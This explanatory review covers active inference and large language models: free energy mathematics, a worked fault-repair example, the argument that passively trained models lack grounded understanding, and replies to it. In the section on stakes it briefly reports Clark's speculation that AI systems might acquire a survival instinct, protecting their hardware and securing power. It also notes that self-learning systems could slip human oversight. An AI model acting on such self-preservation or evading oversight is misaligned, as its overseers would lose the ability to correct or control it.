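# Large language models and active inference: the missing-loop argument, hybrid agents and their safety

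## How active inference describes an agent, and where a language model could fit

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how an agent perceives, learns and acts. Its central claim is that all three serve the single purpose of keeping the agent's observations close to what its internal model of the world predicts and prefers. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory with many collaborators. They built on the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is an unconscious inference about the causes of sensation. Psychiatrists have since used the theory to model delusions and depression, and engineers have used it to control robots and cameras.

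Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their behaviour differently, by learning to predict text. Because prediction is also central to active inference, researchers have compared the two. Some argue that a language model lacks a loop that the theory requires, in which an agent acts and then observes what its action caused. Others have combined the two, putting a language model inside an active inference agent or an active inference controller above a language model, and some claim that the result is better grounded in the world, or safer. Judging these claims requires the theory's vocabulary and a little of its mathematics.

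### Hidden states, observations and surprise

An active inference agent has no direct access to the world. It receives observations, which are caused by facts about the world called hidden states. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, illustrate the distinction with a laboratory task in which a person must remember where a target flashed on a screen and look there after a delay. The observations are the images on the screen, the felt position of the eyes, and feedback on whether the answer was correct. The hidden states are the direction of gaze, the location of the target, and the current stage of the task.

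The agent's generative model is a probability model that connects hidden states to observations. It has a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Where time matters, it also has a transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another depending on what the agent does. The model may differ from the real process in the world. In this literature, an agent's "beliefs" are only probability distributions over hidden states, so the word applies to a camera controller as well as to a person.

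A model lets us measure how unexpected an observation is. If the model gives observation o the probability P(o), the surprise of o is −ln P(o), the negative natural logarithm, measured in nats. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.693 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.605. Friston starts from the claim that a living thing must stay out of states that are surprising in this sense. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a fish out of water, which soon dies. Being out of water is both improbable and undesirable for a fish. We ordinarily distinguish these two ideas, but the theory deliberately merges them, which lets it express goals as probabilities.

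In active inference, the boundary between an agent and its world is called a Markov blanket. It consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the agent, and active states, through which the agent affects the world. Given the blanket's states, the agent's internal states are statistically independent of the world outside, so the agent can learn about the world only through its sensory states and change it only through its active states.

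### Variational free energy

To compute surprise exactly, an agent would have to sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and in a world of realistic size that sum is out of reach. Active inference borrows a workaround from machine learning. The agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) over the hidden states s, and adjusts it to lower a quantity that it can compute, the variational free energy F:

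F = E[ ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ]

Here P(o, s) is the probability that the generative model gives to observation o and state s together, and E[ ] is an average over states, weighted by the agent's belief Q(s). The same quantity can take two other forms:

F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s) ) − E[ ln P(o | s) ], which is complexity minus accuracy

F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o), which is divergence from the true posterior minus log evidence

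KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. P(s) is the prior and P(o | s) is the likelihood. P(s | o) is the posterior, the belief that applying Bayes' rule exactly would give. The log evidence, ln P(o), is the negative of surprise.

People normally compute F in the first form. Accuracy is high when the states the agent believes in make the observation probable, and complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from the prior. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, compare the complexity term to the penalties that statisticians use against overfitting. The second form shows why lowering F is worthwhile. Since a divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise, and it equals the surprise when Q matches the true posterior.

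The second form also separates perception from action. The agent perceives by changing Q, which shrinks the divergence, and acts by changing the observation itself, which can bring about one that is more probable under its model. Pezzulo and colleagues count using one quantity for both perception and action among the theory's main innovations.

### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that the agent already has. A choice of action concerns observations still to come, and for these the theory has a second quantity, the expected free energy G. It scores a policy, written π, which is a sequence of actions that the agent could take:

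G(π) = − E[ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln P(o | C) ]

Q(s | π) is what the agent expects the hidden states to be if it follows π, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after also receiving observation o. P(o | C) represents the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, with high probability for those it wants. The averages are over the states and observations that the agent expects under π.

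A policy's score, G, combines two averages. The first is epistemic value, or expected information gain, which measures how far the agent's beliefs would move, on average, once the observations came in. The second is pragmatic value, the expected log probability of the observations under the agent's preferences. G is the negative of their sum, so a policy with a low score is expected to give the agent information, lead to preferred observations, or do some of both. The score of a policy with several steps is the sum of the scores of its steps. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) makes each policy's probability proportional to exp(−G), so better policies are more probable but not certain.

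G can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how noisy the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines risk over states of the world outside the agent instead. It points out that an agent that avoids ambiguity will tend to look where its observations are clear, like a person who searches for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

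An agent may want to find out about more than hidden states. Friston and colleagues also score information gain about the model's parameters, which they call novelty, and they add a third kind, about which of several candidate models is right.

### The discrete model: A, B, C and D

Most of the work relevant to language models uses a version of active inference with finite lists of states and observations, in which time moves in steps. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes this version in full. Four arrays of probabilities specify such an agent.

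- A holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state.
- B holds the transition probabilities. In the Python library *pymdp* (2022) it is a table of size S × S × U, for S states and U actions: for each action, the probability of moving from any state to any other.
- C holds the preferences over observations. It does the work that a reward function does in reinforcement learning.
- D holds the agent's beliefs about the state at the first step.

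The letters follow a convention, which *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) also uses, but some writers depart from it. In Friston and colleagues' paper, capital C is a prior over how states change, and lowercase c denotes preferences. The arrays can also change over time. A common scheme keeps running counts of how often each state and observation have occurred together and computes A from them, so that learning becomes a slower kind of belief updating. One proposal writes the four parts as ordinary sentences instead of numbers.

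### A machine with one fault

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A machine is broken, and the fault is in either its pump or its valve. The agent can repair one part, which works only if the fault is there, or run a test that identifies the faulty part correctly 90% of the time.

The D array gives each part a probability of 0.5. In B, the original fault stays where it was, and the action determines only whether the agent has tested or repaired something. A specifies that the test is 90% reliable and that a repair always fixes the machine if it hits the right part and never otherwise. For C, suppose the agent gives "fixed" a probability of 0.59, each of the two test readings 0.2, and "still broken" 0.01.

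If the agent repairs the pump, it has an even chance of "fixed", which has a penalty of −ln 0.59 = 0.528 nats, and of "still broken", which has a penalty of 4.605. The average is 2.566. Either outcome would reveal where the fault had been, removing all ln 2 = 0.693 nats of the agent's uncertainty. Repairing the pump therefore scores 2.566 − 0.693 = 1.873, and repairing the valve scores the same by symmetry. A test has a penalty of 1.609 whichever reading comes up, and would raise the agent's belief in one of the two faults from 0.5 to 0.9, an information gain of 0.368. Testing scores 1.609 − 0.368 = 1.241, which is lower than either repair, so the agent tests.

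| Belief that the fault is in the pump | Action | Expected cost under the preferences | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | repair the pump | 2.566 | 0.693 | 1.873 |
| 0.5 | run the test | 1.609 | 0.368 | 1.241 |
| 0.95 | repair the pump | 0.732 | 0.199 | 0.533 |
| 0.95 | run the test | 1.609 | 0.080 | 1.530 |

At a belief of 0.95 the order reverses. The test has little left to teach, the repair will very probably work, and the agent repairs the pump. (The last column rounds after subtracting.)

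At 0.5, the agent tests because its preferences give "still broken" such a low probability that an action with an even chance of that outcome scores very badly. Curiosity does not explain the choice, since repairing is the more informative action at that point, as the table shows. Information gain does affect when the agent stops testing. An agent that counted only pragmatic value would go on testing until it was about 73% sure that the pump was at fault, while the full score switches to repairing at about 66%, because a failed repair is also informative. The choice also depends on how the agent turns scores into actions. If it takes the most probable policy, it always tests at the start, but if it draws a policy at random in proportion to exp(−G), it tests only about 48% of the time.

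Now suppose the test points to the pump. While the agent still holds its old belief of 0.5, its variational free energy is 1.204. Complexity is zero, but accuracy is poor because the agent gives half its belief to a state that makes the reading improbable. Moving the belief to 0.9 adds 0.368 of complexity but improves accuracy enough to lower the total to 0.693. This equals the surprise of a reading that had a probability of 0.5, so the bound is tight and no further change of belief can lower the free energy for this observation. With the new belief, repairing the pump scores lower than another test (0.610 against 1.463), so the agent repairs it.

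The natural plan, "test, then repair whichever part the test shows to be faulty", is not a policy in the sense used here, because its second action depends on an observation still to come. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) states that the standard score applies to fixed sequences of future actions and does not itself represent choices that depend on what happens along the way. The agent above gets around this by scoring one step at a time and starting again after each observation. Where looking one step ahead is not enough, designers add a search over branching futures, which takes considerable computation.

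### Does an agent need expected free energy?

The usual argument for G is that agents minimise free energy, and because they must also deal with a future whose observations they cannot yet know, they minimise the free energy they expect. Several researchers have argued that the second claim does not follow from the first.

Millidge and colleagues defined a "free energy of the future", which they consider the natural extension of variational free energy into the future. It uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, where the usual formula for G uses the belief it holds before. This change reverses the sign of the information term, so an agent that minimised the free energy of the future would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so curiosity is, in their words, "present by construction".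 They object to the derivation rather than to curiosity itself, and propose replacing G with the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. This divergence has the same information-seeking term and reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation has been made.

The lack of an established link between expected and variational free energy is awkward for the theory. Without that link, according to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), nobody can claim that an agent that minimises expected free energy also minimises variational free energy.

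One reply is to move the information-seeking term from the objective into the generative model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep variational free energy as the only objective and add "epistemic priors" to the model, which make informative courses of action more probable from the start. Minimising this objective on the enlarged model then gives the expected value of G plus a complexity term. They tested this on a T-shaped maze where visiting a cue reveals which arm holds the reward, a maze with random transitions, and a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door. The priors produced information-seeking behaviour, and in the random maze their agents, which could condition an action on the current state, did better than agents with fixed plans. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message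 Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that must also learn their model's parameters.

This is tidier, since one procedure now covers both perceiving and planning, but it is less clear that it answers Millidge and colleagues. Each epistemic prior is a function of the agent's own current beliefs, chosen to yield the terms of G, so the designer still has to build in curiosity, now through the model instead of the objective.

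Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, drops expected free energy (G). He treats future states and observations as further hidden variables and has the agent minimise a single divergence between its approximate distribution over past and future and its model of the world. For the past, this divergence is the same as variational free energy. For the future, it differs from a carefully derived G only by an entropy term, which he thinks could guard against overconfident predictions. He also finds a flaw in the usual derivation of G, which relies on two approximations that together make hidden states and observations independent, so that no observation could carry any information about the state. His own updates are guaranteed to lower the objective at every step, which he says is impossible for G under any of its definitions. He supports his approach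 with a mathematical derivation and leaves the practical value of the entropy term to experiment.

These critics cast doubt on the claim that exploration follows from the single principle of minimising free energy, but none of them shows that using G makes an agent perform worse. If a system that combines G with a language model succeeds, that is therefore evidence that G is a useful scoring rule, and the derivation from first principles adds little support.

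### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, most of which are set during pretraining. The network receives long stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This lowers the average of −ln P(next token), which is surprise in the sense above. The network outputs these probabilities directly, so surprise can be computed without a bound. The network also takes no action during pretraining, because the text already exists and its predictions don't change what comes next. This is passive training, the stage that the missing-loop argument is about.

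Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen text, such as questions with good answers, and is equally passive. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine what it learns from. The model produces answers, something scores them (human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs correctly), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In-context learning changes no weights, but examples or results in the prompt shift the model's predictions for as long as they remain in its context. A language model agent, which takes actions through tools and reads the results, depends on in-context learning for most of what it learns during a task.

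Friston and colleagues argue that although a system can learn to infer, "one cannot learn to be curious". Expected information gain depends on what the agent currently believes, and beliefs change with experience, so they conclude that there is no fixed mapping from observations to the best exploratory action for a network to learn. This argument is convincing for a network that reacts only to its latest observation. It is weaker for one that receives its whole history as input, as a language model with a long prompt does, because a Bayesian agent's beliefs are themselves a fixed function of its prior and its history. Whether training gives a language model anything like curiosity is therefore a question for experiments.

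### Three roles for a language model

People use active inference both to describe existing agents and to build new ones, and a language model's role depends on which of the two they are doing.

Active inference can be used to describe a language model, by asking what its observations, actions and preferences are, and whether its acting and observing form a loop. Kenny says in passing that an organism must predict its sensations much as a language model predicts text. The difficulty is that the theory fits very easily. Da Costa and colleagues state that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. If so, calling a language model an active inference agent conveys little unless one also specifies the implicit model and preferences.

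A language model can supply the generative model. Writing A, B, C and D by hand is feasible for a machine with two parts but impractical for an office or a hospital, and a language model has learned a lot about how such places work. It can propose which states to track, or estimate how probable an observation is in each of them, and leave active inference to score the policies. *Towards smart and adaptive agents for active sensing on edge devices* (Vyas, Pižurica and colleagues, 2025) pairs active inference with a small object detector, which has 2.3 million parameters and is attached to a camera that can pan and tilt. The detector takes as little as 22 milliseconds per image and reports which blocks of a grid contain an object. An active inference module holds a belief about every block, including those out of view, and picks where to look next. When it has a preference for seeing the object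 in the centre block, the camera tracks the object. When nothing of interest is in sight, the camera sweeps the blocks it has not yet seen, because the information gain is highest there. The paper reports timings for the detector and demonstrates the camera's behaviour qualitatively. However, the detector supplies only observations, and the researchers wrote the generative model themselves. Using a language model to write it is riskier, because an error in the generative model distorts every belief and score that follows.

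The recipe also allows the reverse arrangement, in which an active inference controller uses the language model as a tool. The controller's actions include choosing which prompt to send, whether to ask again and when to stop, and its observations are properties of the responses. Its A and B arrays describe how the language model tends to behave, not what the language model has learned about the world, and they can be small enough to write down and inspect.

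## The argument that passively trained models lack grounded understanding

The main statement of the missing-loop argument is *Generating meaning*, a 2024 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Pezzulo, Parr and three others, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. They accept that brains and systems such as ChatGPT both rely on generative models, but argue that the two acquire and use those models in fundamentally different ways. Their case is theoretical and does not rest on an experiment comparing two kinds of learner.

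### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A living thing's generative model serves to control the exchanges with the world that keep it alive.
2. To do this, the model must predict what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions.
3. Because the organism acts, it can intervene on the world and so keep testing its model.
4. These interactions give it "core understanding and a sense of mattering", and its later knowledge rests on both.
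5. Generative AI systems learn their models passively, from data that their own actions did not produce.
6. Passive training therefore does not give them genuine understanding.

The quoted words come from the article's list of highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024).

*Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint by an overlapping group, supports the first two premises. It describes an animal under the midday sun that predicts a body temperature of about 37°C and looks for shade when it senses a different temperature. The prediction works like the setting on a thermostat.

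Another simulation models a finger whose posture is a single angle. In one run the finger is vertical, but the agent believes it is horizontal. The agent cannot move the finger, and prediction errors correct its belief within about 100 steps. In another run the agent prefers a horizontal finger and can move it. The preference pulls the belief towards horizontal, which conflicts with the angle sensed at the joint, and the agent resolves the conflict by moving the finger until the real, believed and preferred angles agree. In a final run the agent has the same preference but cannot move the finger. The finger stays vertical, and the preference only distorts the agent's perception, so its belief settles between the real angle and the preferred one.

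The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is harder to justify. Facts about animals can show that animals come to understand the world by acting, but the conclusion requires that no system can come to understand it in any other way. *Generating meaning* is committed to this claim, since it calls intervention "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

The argument conflates three possible reasons why acting would be essential to grounded understanding. The causal reason is that observation alone can't show what would happen if somebody intervened. The semantic reason is that words have no meaning for a system that has never had sensory and bodily contact with what they are about. The motivational reason is that nothing is at stake for a language model, so nothing matters to it. These claims need different evidence, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

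### What watching cannot settle

In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) writes that seeing his cat is correlated with seeing his furniture, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail does cause the wailing and scratching that follow. A creature that has to act needs to tell correlation from causation, and Clark argues that predicting the results of its own actions helps it learn to do so.

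Observation reveals causal structure in some cases, but in general it doesn't. Suppose a control panel has two lamps. Each is lit half the time, and on 90% of occasions they are either both on or both off. Either the first lamp's circuit drives the second, or the second drives the first. Both arrangements produce the same pattern, so no amount of watching can show which is right. Now suppose a person switches the first lamp on by hand. If the first drives the second, the second will light 90% of the time; if not, it will light 50% of the time. For someone who begins undecided, watching has an expected information gain of zero on this question, while one press of the switch has an expected gain of 0.102 nats.

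The usual reply is that text includes reports from people who intervened. If an engineer's log says that she turned on one lamp forty times and a second lamp lit on thirty-six of them, a reader can infer that the lamps are connected without touching the panel. Laboratory reports, repair manuals, recipes and accident investigations also record interventions and their results. The causal argument requires that somebody intervened and that the record identifies the intervention as one, but that person doesn't have to be the learner.

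Clark grants that words give language models "a real window onto our world", and describes their training text as a "verbal fossil trail" of the effects of human actions. He compares a language model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but cannot run a new one. This is a much weaker criticism than the claim that passive learners know only correlations. Someone with that library could learn a great deal about causes, and would be stuck only where the books are wrong, incomplete or out of date.

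A sceptic may answer that such a reader merely repeats causal statements and could not work out a new causal relation. Willig and colleagues have argued that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this objection in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, and tested whether an agent could learn, by reading about past experiments, to carry out successful new ones.

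Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, connected by causal links that change in every episode. The agent has five steps to set variables and watch the results, and is then told to make one variable as large as possible. They trained a network only by imitation, on records of an expert that intervened on each variable in turn and then chose the best action. D never influenced E in these training episodes, even indirectly. They then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E.

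The network achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. It had therefore discovered and used a causal link that never appeared in its training data. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, including combinations it had not encountered before. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction, could also apply the same strategy to new cases when its prompt contained a few worked examples of experiments, with explanations and reasoning.

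These results are limited because the training records contained ideal experiments, the worlds were tiny, and Chinchilla, now an old model, needed examples of what to do. They still refute the general claim that a learner must act during training to discover causes later. Follow-up experiments also confirmed part of the argument, since the trained network had to intervene at test time, not just observe.

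"Passive" can mean that a system learned from data it did not produce, or that it cannot act once it is in use. A system can meet one condition without the other. The causal claim is strong only against a system that cannot act. A chatbot that answers from memory is close to this, but a language model agent that runs a program and reads the error message is not. Kulveit argues in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop. Researchers now use interactive games to test how well these models explore when they have the chance.

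### Whether words need a body

The argument about meaning is older than large language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines each unknown word with other unknown words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed solving it by connecting symbols to sensory representations.

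Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that these models face a similar grounding problem. They discuss a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages along an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never come across a coconut or a tree, so its messages may seem to mean nothing except to the people who read them. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail on questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the octopus succeeds and ask whether its words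 would mean anything even then.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which they find researchers using in five ways.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to |
|---|---|
| Referential | the thing in the world that it is about |
| Sensorimotor | sensory and motor representations in the same system |
| Relational | other words or representations |
| Communicative | what the speakers in a conversation take to be shared |
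| Epistemic | entries in a store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, since other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. Harnad's own solution has the same flaw because it ties symbols to sensory representations but doesn't explain what makes those representations about anything.

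They support this with a thought experiment of their own. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth, the "sensorigraph", which records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers train a neural network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. Yet it would have no more direct contact with a football than a language model has, because both learn to predict records of other people's interactions with the world.

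This case also helps show what active inference theorists must mean. The recordings contain both actions and the sensations that followed, so the network can't be short of bodily data. According to the argument in *Generating meaning*, the network would still be passive, because it did not choose any of the actions and could not test its model by choosing others. Adding images, video or robot recordings to a language model's training data might make it much more capable, but would not by itself answer the argument.

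Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on philosophers' theories of representation for two conditions that would connect an internal state to the world. First, the state must carry information about something because of a causal connection, and the system must use that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for a system that uses it as a sign of fire. Second, the state must have a history of selection or learning that gives it a function, because otherwise it could never be wrong. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire without an edge.

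Text alone may supply some of the causal connection. Colours and directions have a structure (red is closer to orange than to green), and people's use of words partly reflects it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which researchers recovered the coordinates of cities from language models' representations with better-than-chance accuracy, which was higher for larger models. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 how a few direction words matched positions in a grid made of text characters. The model extended these matches to new grids, including rotated ones, and did something similar with colour names and numerical colour codes.

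The pair's own reasoning implies that a matching structure is not sufficient. Indefinitely many networks of words could be internally consistent, and something must explain why a model has one that fits our world. They argue that models fine-tuned with human feedback, in particular, have the right causal and historical relations to the world. This might work if raters reward true answers, since training would then select internal states partly for how well they track the facts. However, raters can reward only what seems true to them. Where this differs from the truth, the states may acquire the function of tracking the raters' approval, and the theory would then imply that a model's words are about something other than what we assume.

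*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives more weight to relations between words. It argues that if language models refer to anything, they do so because people's practice of referring to things has left traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations inside the model. On this view, a language model inherits its contact with the world from people. People inherit some of theirs from other speakers too, since they can talk about Paris without having been there, but they also have direct contact with many other things.

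These arguments make it doubtful that a system needs a body for its words to refer, but they don't establish that language models understand what they say. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly set that question aside and deny claiming that the models "know" what they mean. *Generating meaning* is about understanding, so its defenders could accept all these arguments and still keep their conclusion. They would then have to say what understanding involves beyond reference and causal knowledge, and the obvious remaining candidate is that things matter to the one who understands.

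### Having something at stake

Many of the predictions that shape human experience concern the body. Clark notes that we feel thirst before we are dangerously dehydrated, which lets us act in time. These predictions matter especially because they help us stay alive. A language model has no body to maintain, and a wrong answer about the boiling point of water has no consequences for it.

This seems correct as a description of current systems. Training favours some outputs over others, and reinforcement learning gives a model something that resembles preferences, but a high score does not keep the model in existence the way food keeps an animal alive. It is harder to say whether active inference explains why this difference matters.

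In active inference, an animal's expectation of a body temperature near 37°C has the same mathematical form as the preference that Vyas and colleagues gave their camera for seeing an object in the centre of its view. Few people would say that the object's position matters to the camera, so the mathematics can't be what makes things matter to the animal. The difference must be that an animal dies if its temperature goes too far wrong, and an engineer does not reproduce this by specifying preferences in a C array. A hybrid agent, which combines a language model with an explicit active inference scheme, would therefore lack a sense of mattering for the same reason that a language model does.

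It is also unclear whether understanding requires anything to be at stake. People understand prime numbers and the orbits of distant moons, though nobody's survival depends on them. Defenders reply in premise 4 that such knowledge rests on a core the person acquired earlier through a body with needs. This may be true of people, but showing that it holds for every possible system would require a system that had everything except the stakes and failed to understand as a result. No animal can provide that example, because every animal has needs.

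Clark thinks the gap may not be permanent. He asks whether AI systems could acquire something like a survival instinct, protecting their own hardware and securing their own power. He thinks nothing in their present situation drives them towards this, but he does not rule it out. If the motivational claim is correct, genuine understanding would require such an instinct, and many people would then prefer systems that understand less.

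### Active and passive learning in children

Evidence from infants gives premise 4 some support. At three months, infants can neither grasp objects well nor understand other people's goal-directed actions. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers gave infants of this age Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Picking up toys themselves taught the infants to recognise the same action when an experimenter wearing similar mittens performed it.

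Di Paolo and colleagues, who include Clark, use such findings to contrast how active inference agents and language models learn. An active inference agent chooses how to engage with its surroundings, and what it learns changes how it engages next. It looks for situations that are uncertain but manageable, like a Sudoku player who prefers puzzles that are neither trivial nor impossible. On their account, reducing error faster than expected feels good, and this keeps the learner at the edge of its abilities. A language model in pretraining does not choose what to read next and has no drive towards the material from which it could learn most. They link this passivity to language models' difficulty in transferring knowledge from one dataset to another and to the false statements they produce.

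The contrast is a fair description of pretraining, but the link to these weaknesses is speculative, because they give no evidence that the lack of action causes either one. Active learners also make things up. The mittens study shows that acting helps infants understand actions, but it is not evidence about a learner that has read a million descriptions of grasping. They say that current models do not appear to have true understanding, but they take no position on whether these models are cognitive systems, and they think near-future designs could change the answer. They add that even if language models did understand, that understanding would rest on the embodied experience of the people who wrote the text.

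For education, they recommend the Montessori classroom, where teachers set out materials that let children discover and correct their own mistakes. In such a classroom, a language model could, for instance, point out errors in a child's writing and suggest resources for fixing them, without correcting them itself.

### Proposals for training through interaction

If passive training is the problem, the remedy is to let AI systems learn by acting. The highlights of *Generating meaning* suggest that future systems might learn from embodied engagement with the world before, or instead of, training passively. The commentary *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) develops this suggestion and compares three ways of building AI systems and robots that operate in the physical world.

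Engineers could continue to scale up current methods, adding video, robot data, human demonstrations and simulated practice. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston accept that no fundamentally new concepts may be necessary, and that for many applications it may not matter whether a robot that tidies a house or helps a carer "understands" anything. Their main concern is that a system that learns only from human data may be unable to go beyond what humans know. It may also adapt poorly to noise and ambiguity, so that we would have to redesign homes, factories and roads to suit it.

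The alternative is for systems to learn by interacting with their surroundings. Such a system could generate effectively endless data, work out causes by experiment, and find solutions no person has thought of. This would take substantial time, energy and computing. Real machines are subject to friction, wear and delays, and methods that succeed in games with clear scores have been hard to extend to the real world. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston also see a safety problem, because a system that learns on its own gives people fewer opportunities to oversee it and may arrive at strategies they cannot interpret.

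They therefore propose that systems learn together with people, as children do with parents and teachers. Just as a footballer learns to pass among team-mates who are ready to receive the ball, an AI system would learn about the world while coordinating with humans who are learning about it too. They hypothesize that such a system would develop representations that match ours from the outset, including our social and moral norms, and that we could trust it for some of the reasons we trust one another. They accept that it might lose some superhuman abilities as a result.

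The earlier article claimed that acting is essential to understanding, but the 2025 commentary treats this as an open question. It allows that, with large and varied enough data, "agency may be unnecessary", and asks whether scaling might eventually overcome the limits of present models. It also focuses less on what AI systems lack and more on the potential benefits, drawbacks and risks of interactive learning, and it includes other people in the loop.

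The commentary also gives the body a smaller role. The abstract of *Generating meaning* describes the generative models of living organisms as "inextricably anchored to the body and world". In 2025, Pezzulo and colleagues say that learning through interaction could also benefit systems without bodies, such as a digital sports coach that learns which advice works from athletes' results. If a software coach can close the loop, then in principle a language model that learns from the results of its own actions can too. Some language models already do so in part. A model trained on whether the programs it writes run receives evidence that no person wrote down beforehand. The supposed limit at human knowledge applies to a system that only imitates, and Pezzulo and colleagues leave out this kind of learning when they describe current training as almost exclusively passive.

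They present no system that has learned in the way they recommend. They write that training through social interaction is still largely unexplored and that nobody has shown it to be feasible or effective. Self-driving cars and household robots still rely on highly simplified models of social interaction, even where people guide the learning.

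## The reply that language models are active inference agents with a slow feedback loop

One reply to the missing-loop argument is that language models do lack a tight connection between what they do and what they observe, but that this doesn't make them different in kind from organisms. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, set it out in April 2023 in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) turned the idea into a short paper, *Predictive Minds*. Neither the post nor the paper reports an experiment.

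They were arguing against the popular idea that a language model is a "simulator", which imitates the processes that produce text but does not act on the world. Kulveit told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), that he worried about people basing safety claims on this idea. In his view, a pure predictor is unstable, because it tends to turn into something like an agent once its outputs can influence its later inputs.

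### Training as perception, output as action

The argument begins by matching the parts of a language model to the parts of an active inference agent.

| Active inference | Language model |
|---|---|
| Generative model | The trained network |
| Sensory input | The next token of the training text |
| Perception and learning | Changing the weights to lower prediction error |
| Active states of the Markov blanket | The tokens that the model outputs |
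| The world beyond the blanket | Readers, software and the internet |
| Preferences | No clear counterpart in pretraining |

The perceptual half of this claim is easy to accept, since pretraining does lower the average surprise of text. Kulveit and colleagues add that text reflects the world, so a good enough predictor of text must also model the world, and they cite research that found such models inside trained networks. However, people who think of language models as simulators also expect them to contain world models, so this evidence does not favour active inference over the view it was meant to replace.

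In another conceptual paper, *Free Energy Principle and Active Inference in Neural Language Models*, Raffa and Acciai (2024) argue that brains and language models share the goal of minimising prediction error, and they call language models "undesigned cognitive architectures". Yet they describe the models as passive, because they learn from static data and do not look for information that would reduce their uncertainty. The perceptual half alone establishes little, since a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature also minimises prediction error. The comparison with organisms therefore depends on the active half.

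Kulveit and colleagues list four ways in which a language model's output changes the world:

- People publish the text on web pages.
- Users ask for plans and then carry them out.
- Other software takes the text as input.
- People pick up ideas and ways of thinking from the model.

The earlier post describes a slower effect of the last kind, in which people converge on the same concepts because their schools use the same model. On this account every token is a tiny action, and some of its effects end up in public text that a later model may train on. A language model has no tangible body, but it is physically situated because it interacts with part of the universe. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call its supposed inability to act "mostly a matter of degree".

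The remaining difference is in how the effects of an action return to the system. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. By one estimate, developers in 2023 trained a new generation of a language model about once a year, and most effects of the previous generation did not feed into that training. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a difference in kind. It defines physical agents partly by a closed loop, which runs from sensors through inference and actuators to the world and back, and so separates them from "offline" systems. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because on both views it matters whether a system's actions alter what it later senses, and a loop that took a year would still count as closed if the effects came back.

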